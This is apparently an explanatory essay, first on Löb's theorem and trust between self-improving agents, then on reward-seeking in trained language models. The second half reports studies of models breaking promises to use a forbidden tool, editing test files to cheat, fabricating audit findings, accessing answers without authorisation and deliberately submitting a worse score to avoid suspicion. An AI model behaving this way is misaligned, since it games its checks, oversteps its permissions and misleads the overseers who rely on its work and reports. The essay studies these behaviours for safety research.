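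By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove "if my proof system proves that the machine will make the clips, then the machine will make the clips" only if it can already prove that the machine will make the clips. It would therefore have to check each of its successor's acts itself, which defeats the purpose of having a more capable successor. A consistent agent also cannot prove that everything its proof system proves is true. If it could, it could prove "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

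The obstacle is a strict form of the difference between predicting a belief and sharing it. Someone who sets the bedroom clock ten minutes fast predicts that they will hold a belief they know to be false. The Löbian agent can't prove the step from "my successor will believe this" to "this is true", even if its successor never makes a mistake.

An agent that follows the outcome rule wants the clips, so it has to judge whether its successor's beliefs will be true. An agent that follows the estimate rule would not need this step, because it wants its successor's estimate to be high and only has to predict what the successor will believe.

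The obstacle also affects agents that don't build successors. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when the agents they describe can reason about themselves. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

An agent with stronger axioms can approve a successor with weaker ones, but the axioms might then get weaker with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue such a sequence forever without the agents' powers of proof falling below a set level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, perhaps by restricting which parts of its code the machine can rewrite. This makes the trust problem easier but leaves the successor less independent.

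### Trust without proof

People rarely demand proof before they trust someone, and agents could also rely on probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that makes reasoned estimates instead of proofs might be able to trust itself. *Seeking Collaborators* reports a limited result of this kind for agents based on logical induction.

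In 2025 Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility using updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. It doesn't need to know which acts it will choose later, only that it will choose them by the same rule.

The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must not expect its separate choices to be badly coordinated. It must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They hope to use logical induction to replace these assumptions, but an agent's early credences under it can be almost arbitrary,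 so they are a poor basis for commitments.

Some limits remain even if the agent gives up on formal proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers gates, which are programs that always finish and either accept or reject a proposed update. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose the present program scores 0, and the proposed update is a program that runs the gate on itself, then scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the update, it has accepted something no better than the original, and if it rejects the update, it has turned down an improvement. The same limit applies to gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

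Designers can still build a gate that never accepts a bad update, since a gate that rejects everything meets that standard. They can also limit the test to a fixed running time and a finite list of proposals, and check every proposal. But the guarantee applies only to the score on the limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls.

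Current self-improving systems use tests like these. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions with high benchmark scores. The paper reports that a version's score doesn't match its potential for further improvement.

### Which troubles come from the outcome rule?

The agent that takes the $5 is wrong about what would happen if it took the $10, but it isn't confusing money with its own estimate of money. It gets $5 and correctly believes that it has $5. An agent that followed the estimate rule and relied on the same spurious proof would also take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Under the outcome rule, the agent should consider what would follow if it did, and an agent that does this correctly will take the $10.

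Correcting that mistake doesn't settle what to do about copies. Two agents can follow the outcome rule perfectly, with the same credences and the same desire for money, yet one keeps its $5 while the other sends $10. They differ in how they suppose their own acts, and the rule doesn't specify which way is right.

Even when an agent's supposition is correct, it can still be hard for the agent to trust a successor. The realistic chess player avoided this problem because, in the model, it could calculate exactly what each successor would do. A real agent usually can't do that for a successor more capable than itself. It can follow the outcome rule using its credences about the successor, but it may reject a good successor or accept a bad one.

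## Trained models that can serve the grader or the task

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no utility function written by its designers. Its developers train a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict text, and then adjust the weights further according to how well its answers score. Researchers have to study the finished model's behaviour and internal workings to learn whether it pursues the task, the score or neither.

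### What a score does to a network

The second stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a set of tests that run the model's code, or another model that rates answers. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, each attempt changes the weights θ by:

change in θ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log P(attempt | θ)

Here R is the score, b is a baseline such as the average score, and α sets the step size. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the same attempt more likely. The update therefore makes attempts that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

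The score is only a multiplier in this formula. It strengthens whatever computation produced the attempt, and different computations can produce the same attempt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Running right and looking for the coin both earned full reward in training, so the formula could not favour the intended behaviour.

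### Turner's argument and the replies

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward reshapes a network without giving it reward as a goal. Many writers on AI safety at the time expected very capable trained systems to pursue reward. Turner argued that a robot rewarded for picking up trash might acquire only a reflex to grab any trash in the centre of its view. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If trained with reward for eating pizza, such an agent would choose the reward with no pizza over the pizza with no reward.

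In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to "model-free" policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's choices directly without teaching it to plan with a model of its environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern had objected that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest, as AIXI does, targets reward by construction. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes an intermediate case, in which a learning algorithm keeps adjusting an agent's motivations until they predict reward very accurately. Those motivations may then fit the reward function's errors too. For example, if human approval earns reward, the agent may force people to approve.

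Developers of language models use policy-gradient methods, so Turner's argument covers much of their training. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning and can reason in words about what a grader will check. If that reasoning raises its scores, training will strengthen it like any other habit. Turner's argument therefore shows that training with reward doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't settle whether a particular model has learned it.

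Some models do keep track of their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A reply to *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a later defence of Turner's argument, expresses doubt that OpenAI's o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but suggests that training may still make capable models at least partly pursue whatever training favours.

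### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader. Asking the model is unreliable, and so is stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because the model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

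The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented memos, articles and textbooks, using about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what some authority preferred but never how AI models behaved, because a model could simply have imitated descriptions of AI behaviour. The four authorities were OpenAI's automated code grader, people who use AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Their supposed preferences concerned three Python style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

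Teaching a model only that the grader likes double quotes would prove little, because the model might infer that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D prefers the opposite, and the second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that have feature f, the measure is:

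Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

In a simple model of our own, this comparison removes the trained model's existing tendency to use double quotes. Let c be that tendency, and let g and d be the weights the trained model gives to the grader and to the other authority. If the first copy's logit is c + g − d and the second's is c − g + d, then c cancels out and Δ = 2(g − d). Because Δ depends only on the difference between the two weights, it can rise because g goes up or because d goes down.

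### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, from a run that trained o3 for capability without safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then examined the code that the copies wrote in 14 coding evaluations.

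On average, Δ rose between the early and late checkpoints for every pair of authorities that included the grader, with an estimated probability of 1.000 that each rise was real. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. This pattern suggests that the grader gained weight, unless the other three authorities all lost about the same amount. If only users had lost weight, the gap between users and leadership would also have changed. The rise was clearest on short Python problems and on a test involving a promise. On two of the other main tests, it was smaller and, for some pairs, uncertain.

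The promise test also measures honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with Δ calculated from the published percentages.

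| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, the odds of a broken promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and increased almost 70-fold at the late one. A second test, in which the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

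The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion made little difference. But it kept its word when told that the grader rewards honesty. We would expect this from a model that already assumed that finishing the task was what counted. In one transcript, the late model understands what it is promising. It recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that its grader usually checks whether the tests pass, makes the promise and then uses the tool.

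### Checks on the measure

Højmark and colleagues tested whether Δ identifies what a model serves by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. On short Python problems, Δ identified the right authority for all three. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new loyalty to users was the weakest of the three. That explanation is plausible, but the check was supposed to use models whose loyalties were known, so the result leaves some doubt about small gaps.

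Models that cheat provide an independent check. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original, and Redwood had also judged that this model absorbed the training less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

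Højmark and colleagues found that neither better learning from the documents nor longer reasoning in later checkpoints accounts for the results. They did not broadly compare the retrained copies with the originals on unrelated prompts, so the retraining may have had other effects. The upward trend also comes from a single training run.

A first attempt to reproduce the effect in another model failed. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents didn't work well, since they had to revise their own extensively. However, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled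 how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. A model can evidently become more alert to tests without becoming more willing to serve the grader.

### When training favours reward-seeking

Suppose a model uses one strategy with probability p and otherwise uses another, and the strategies score r₁ and r₂ on average. Under REINFORCE, the expected change in the log-odds of the first strategy is:

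α · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₂)

If both strategies score the same, the expected change is zero. A rare strategy spreads slowly at first. With the same advantage in score, a strategy's log-odds grow 250 times faster when p is 1/2 than when p is 1/1,000.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a more general account, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

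Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* (2026), which uses an earlier toy model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced on 1,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but on only ten attempts if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards and supplying it can help on all 10,000 attempts in either case.

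In the toy model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each time its initial probability drops tenfold, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works across environments and isn't reward-seeking. The objection shows that generality alone doesn't decide which strategy training favours. Doing what the user intended is general too, and it scores as well as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards it. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where it is easier to learn or the grader makes mistakes. Adding accurately graded tasks won't remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model gets full marks on them.

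### Models that exploit or set their own scores

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Paul Rosu and Rowan Wang trained Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to audit other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first two scoring schemes failed. One scored the auditor by how concerning its findings looked, and the other gave an all-or-nothing reward on models with a behaviour planted in their instructions. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

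In a third scheme, a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and some of the models had nothing planted in them. Haiku then scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with an audit quality score of 68.0 for Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6.

The failed auditors might have been trying to get a high score, but an auditor that sincerely wanted to find problems and overrated its evidence would have written similar reports. Rewarding auditors for raising alarms strengthens credulity as readily as deceit. Giving them contrasting beliefs about what their judge rewards could help distinguish the two explanations. An auditor trying to score well should raise fewer false alarms if it learned that its judge punished them, while a credulous one would presumably continue as before.

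In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, set its own reward. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and chose a reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The training algorithm compared 16 answers to each prompt and made those with above-average ratings more likely. The rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number, so nothing directly taught the model to rate itself highly. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong told the model, when asking for the rating, that it was in training and could use the rating to shape itself.

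All 60 runs started with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, and one produced strings of hyphenated words. Another learned to announce that it had finished a draft worth "a full Band 10/10".

Here the training algorithm comes close to following the estimate rule, since it favours answers that the model itself later rates highly. This doesn't show that the model wants high ratings, because a model that wanted to write good answers but was easily impressed by self-praise would also end up praising itself, and a model with no goal at all might too. Zhong calls the work a toy project and didn't test most of its design choices separately.

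Bad judgement does not explain some other cases well. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A shorter account of their experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4 even though it knew the user had asked for an odd number.

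If designers can't prevent such behaviour, they might at least influence the motive behind it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes giving models a mild, bounded desire for reward. Flawed training would then strengthen that desire rather than a more dangerous one, such as a desire for long-term power.

### Verdicts, estimates and habits

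A grader's verdict is as much a fact about the world as a user's satisfaction. A model that breaks a promise to earn a pass may therefore be following the outcome rule, with the pass as its outcome, like the reward-seeker with a delusion box. Højmark and colleagues measured attachment to the verdict. To detect attachment to the model's own estimate, researchers would need options that separate the two, for example:

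| Option | Task done? | Grader's verdict | Model's later belief | Favoured by a model that pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Fail | It failed | The task |
| B | No | Pass | It failed | The verdict |
| C | No | Fail | It passed | Its own later estimate of the verdict |

Researchers could teach a model about these options with the same kind of documents. But if the model chose B, the contrastive measure would not show why it wanted a pass. It might value approval for its own sake or want to avoid retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that similar motives, such as a model wanting to have its behaviour reinforced in training or to be deployed, are about as plausible as wanting reward and carry different risks. A model's stated reasons may not help either. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, late o3's words supported almost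 any interpretation because it reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think.

The method may also stop working. A reader discussing *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust documents they see in training. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether it will work on more capable models.

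The table assumes that a model consistently pursues one thing, but it may not. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) instead describes a trained model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions and may operate only in certain contexts. How much influence a pattern gains depends on its effects in training and on how likely it was to arise in the first place. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that this vocabulary may suit language models better than the usual one. Such a model could serve users in conversation and the grader in coding tasks, without a single utility function producing both behaviours.

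Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. Their measure doesn't require a utility function, since it records only how much behaviour changes when a belief changes. It could also help show whether a model has stable priorities. If the model gives fixed weights to the grader, users and leadership, as in our simple model, its gap between grader and leadership should equal the gap between grader and users plus the gap between users and leadership. If the gaps don't add up this way, or change between conversation and coding, no single set of weights describes the model.
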